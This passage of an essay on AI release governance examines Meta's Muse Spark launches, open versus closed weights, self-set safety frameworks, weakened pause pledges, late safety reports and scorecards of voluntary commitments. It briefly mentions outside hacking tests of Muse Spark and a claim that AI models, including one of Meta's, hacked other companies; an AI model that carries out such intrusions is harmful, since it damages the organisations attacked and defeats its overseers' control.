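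However, there is some evidence that Meta doesn't consider only sales when it releases a model. According to its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the company launched that model in September without its most intensive reasoning mode, even though having its best mode available at launch would probably have helped sales. Meta held the mode back until it had finished more safety tests.

Overall, a company's commercial position better explains whether it opens or closes its models, while risk better explains delays and conditions. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Zuckerberg said openly in 2024 that Meta would publish models for as long as this helped Meta, and a company can have a business reason for a release and still test the model honestly. But when the company releases the model after testing it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the test was honest or a formality. OpenAI and Z.ai,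 for example, both delayed releasing weights to run safety tests, then published them.

Companies are also inconsistent with one another. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's updated R1. In 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as a possible chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk. DeepSeek published R1's weights with few restrictions, although R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks.

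The comparison is suggestive but has two weaknesses. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, as the three researchers acknowledge. Anthropic also doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so its finding led it to add safeguards to a hosted product rather than withhold weights it would otherwise have released. Still, one company's worry didn't slow another down, which is the main problem with letting each company set its own standard.

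### Companies judge themselves

A company with a safety framework sets its own thresholds, arranges the tests, interprets the results, approves the release and can rewrite the framework afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, criticises this arrangement at several of them. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the body that reviewed the gpt-oss tests. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release that executives wanted. The panel also told Meta to set up a way to audit compliance with its framework. Meta agreed to outside audits that September in the White House accord, which has no means of enforcement.

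The panel's most serious complaint is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

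Companies can reply that they know their models best and that nobody could have written the right rules three years ago. Some revisions have made the rules stricter, as when Meta added loss of control to its framework. A company that weakens a promise may also still act cautiously. The panel criticised Anthropic for retreating from its promise to pause, but in November the company stopped general releases of new frontier models without waiting for anyone else. But outsiders could not have predicted this from Anthropic's written policy, which contained little they could have held the company to if it had decided otherwise.

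Outside testers can only partly solve this problem. When Irregular tested the first Muse Spark, the model solved four of the six hardest individual hacking challenges at least once but could not reliably carry out a whole attack. Publishing results like these would make it harder for Meta to exaggerate how safe the model was, but Meta still decided what the results meant for the release.

### Who else could decide?

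Özcan and colleagues propose that government safety institutes, rather than companies, define the thresholds and the tests, with help from specialists in fields like biology and chemistry. One suggested model is the Scientific Advisory Board of the international body that enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons. The board regularly checks whether new science has created ways around the treaty. Governments could also pair the institutes with intelligence agencies, so that secret information can be used to design the tests without becoming public.

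A developer would then have to make a safety case, which consists of a precise claim about the model, evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For an open model, the claim might be that fine-tuning it to give a novice serious help with a virus would cost at least a million dollars. A hostile team with a million dollars could test this claim by trying to do it.

How open the model may be depends on what the developer can demonstrate:

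- Most models could have open weights, as they do now.
- A model above the threshold that would be valuable to science could go to approved researchers only, in the way that UK Biobank shares medical data.
- Researchers could also use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with it but cannot take the weights away.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

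The sandbox looks safer than letting approved researchers download a model, since LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta started sending it to them. But it would frustrate some researchers, because their work would depend heavily on what the host allows.

The proposal lacks numerical thresholds. Özcan and colleagues leave those to the institutes, which they admit have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models, Singapore's focuses more on how people apply AI, and in 2025 the direction of the American one was uncertain. Governments also can't solve the problem by setting a limit on computing. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said that Muse Spark matched the abilities of one of its Llama 4 models with less than a tenth of the computing, so any useful threshold has to be based on what a model can do.

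The US government has shown that outsiders can check a model before its public release. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its abilities, then launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. But GPT-5.6 was a hosted model, and the government's testing framework excludes open-weight models.

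But an outside body can also use its power badly. When the government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. A regulator that approves releases without publishing its criteria could favour certain companies, or delay a model for political reasons, and nobody could prove it. Amodei has proposed that licensed organisations do the testing, which would spread this power a little. Written, testable criteria like those Özcan and colleagues want would help more, because a company could show that it had met them.

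Courts could also judge companies after something goes wrong. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that this might not work and could curtail open source AI. The second concern is understandable, because a developer that publishes weights would be paying for the acts of strangers it cannot monitor or stop. Strict liability could also push developers to publish only models they have tested very thoroughly, as intended. But the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence against a catastrophe that would bankrupt any company.

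### When do the safety reports come out?

Outsiders can check a company's judgement only if they can read its reasons. Meta promised in April 2026 that its reports would explain test results and release decisions, including "where our evaluations fell short". When it published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it put detailed results in the model card and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Meta gave no date for it, and it is unclear whether the report had appeared by early December.

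| Model | Access on release day | Safety information that day | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Weights | Little on misuse | A peer-reviewed paper, after almost eight months |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Weights | Model card and tests of hostile fine-tuning | – |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected access | A 244-page model card | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Hosted | A full report of more than 100 pages | – |
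| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Weights, after two weeks of hosting | Hacking scores, but no results on refusals or hostile fine-tuning | – |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Weights | Model card | Full report promised "soon" |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* is dated 9 July, and the full report on that model was ready the same day. Meta could still correct that model after releasing it. When it released a model it could not correct, it published the weights before finishing the report. It should have done the reverse, because if readers find a mistake in the tests, Meta can fully act on it only while it alone holds the weights.

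Meta could have tested the model on time even though its report was late. It said that it had completed the evaluation its framework requires, and its model card already gave readers more information than DeepSeek offered in January 2025. Meta may well have kept its promise, since its framework requires only that it update a report "promptly" when it publishes the weights of a hosted model.

The promise is the weak point, because Meta could have published the full report a few weeks before the weights. People had been using Muse Spark 1.2 on Meta's servers since August, so this would not have taken the model away from anyone. The extra safety training for the open version would have needed its own tests, which may explain the delay, but Meta did not have to release the weights on 15 October.

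### How well have companies kept their promises?

Researchers have tried to answer this by scoring companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the promises that companies began making in July 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models or limits which staff can access the weights. They then looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

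The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first, with evidence on 25 of the 30 questions. Meta had evidence on 20, and Apple came last with 4.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights from theft. Eleven companies, including Meta, showed no evidence on any of the three questions about it. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores fit the lower figure. Three companies met two of the questions and two others can have met only one each:

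(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) ≈ 17%

A company that scored zero here published nothing on the subject, but it may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing security in detail could help thieves, and that the companies had promised to report publicly on only some of these matters. Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret, because Meta published the weights of its best model at the time, and the promise covered only unreleased or proprietary weights.

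High scores can mislead too. Companies did best on marking AI-made sound and pictures, with an average of 92%, partly because half of them had no models that make sound or pictures and got the points automatically. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The promises were often so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

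The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and depends more on judgement. Seven experts in AI and its governance read evidence from up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas, weighing the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six results.

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for safety frameworks (Future of Life Institute) |
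|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F |

The two rankings agree quite well, which is some evidence that they measure something real. But both depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' statements and often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that just discloses little.

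Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, possibly because it had published a longer framework and detailed safety reports since the previous edition and had stopped publishing its best model's weights. The grade doesn't reflect Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open, which came out after the evidence ended. Only one of the 37 indicators covers whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is the central question for open weights.

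The institute also campaigns on AI policy. Its president wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could have excellent tests and still disagree with that call. The reviewers are independent of the companies and graded them separately, so this probably affects the totals only slightly.

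Other scores are narrower still. The EU requires a public summary of a model's training data, and AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) evaluates the one Meta published. AIAL gave it 72 out of 100 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness, so readers can learn fairly little from a summary that follows the required form.

No comparably detailed study has scored companies on the Seoul commitments, but the index shows that two signatories failed to meet a basic one. Z.ai and Mistral signed in May 2024, and their safety frameworks were due in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had no published framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. Özcan and colleagues had found in 2025 that Mistral offered only a scheme for moderating what users type. Z.ai helped write a framework in November 2026, but its recommendations don't bind the company.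 Written limits would have been most useful from these two signatories because both publish their models' weights.

None of these scores show whether a company was right to release a particular model. A developer could answer every question from Wang and colleagues perfectly, then release a dangerous model and keep its score. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should at least be specific, apply to companies that can carry them out, and require a public report, for example after six months, on what each company did. That would make broken promises easier to see, but companies could still promise too little.

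### Is "responsible" an excuse for closing models?

Other critics think companies are already too restrictive. In his August 2026 letter, Zuckerberg complained that the discussion of AI was "filled with doom" and that fear had led people to accept an "extreme concentration of power" (quoted in TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*). He also argued that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals" if those labs lead (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

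There is some evidence for this criticism. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed long after safety could have been the reason, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos gave large technology companies a tool that small ones couldn't get. But Anthropic also gave up sales to the general public for two months, which is hard to explain if safety is only an excuse for making money. Zuckerberg's criticism also applies to his own company. Two months after the letter, Meta kept Muse Wonder closed for "security and performance" reasons, which are no more specific than the reasons he objected to when other companies gave them.

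People who agree on little else criticized the letter. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thought Zuckerberg had not faced the danger at all. He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked what made Meta think "they — or anyone — could control" something far more capable. He objects to building such systems, so a better policy on publishing weights would not satisfy him.

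Chan and Ortutay quote Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, as calling Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day". Lane still agreed with him about open models, and thinks that shared access to them helps protect things like voting systems when AI can be used for hacking. But he objects that if everybody used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were completely open. He told the Associated Press, "We, unlike Zuckerberg, hope for as much competition as possible."

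Chris Tozzi, writing for TechTarget, called the letter "a PR move above all" by a company that had fallen behind. He recalled that in 2020, when Apple's new privacy features threatened Meta's advertising income, Meta ran advertisements about standing up to Apple for small businesses. He also noticed that the letter mentions an auction in which people could pay for extra computing, and he fears that with such an auction everybody would get Meta's AI but the rich would get a better version.

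Tozzi also argues that Meta's Llama licence terms, which required the largest technology companies to ask for permission, "undermine the spirit of open source software". The Open Source Initiative had made a similar complaint. Meta has since partly addressed it by releasing Muse Glimmer under a standard open source licence, which gives competitors the same rights as everyone else. But the licence for Muse Spark Open limits commercial hosting and forbids some uses. Meta gave its small model the freest terms and kept commercial control over the large one, which is again what one would expect given its business interests.

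A commercial limit in a licence also does little for safety, since a criminal can download the weights and ignore the limit. Meta is entitled to charge for its work, but these terms protect its revenue and shouldn't count as a safety precaution.

The claim that restrictions favour large firms is harder to assess, because it depends on the restriction. Selective access clearly helped the companies that Anthropic chose. But the American state laws place most of their duties on large developers, so a small laboratory that publishes a model avoids those duties. Large firms also benefit from openness. Nvidia, which joined Meta in lobbying against limits on open weights, sells the chips that people need to run open models.

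Lane argues that open source AI needs support from outside these companies. A hospital or start-up that builds on Meta's models depends on Meta continuing to find openness useful, and many developers who had built on Llama were worried when Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. They could keep the Llama weights they had, but they had no say in whether Meta would release better ones.
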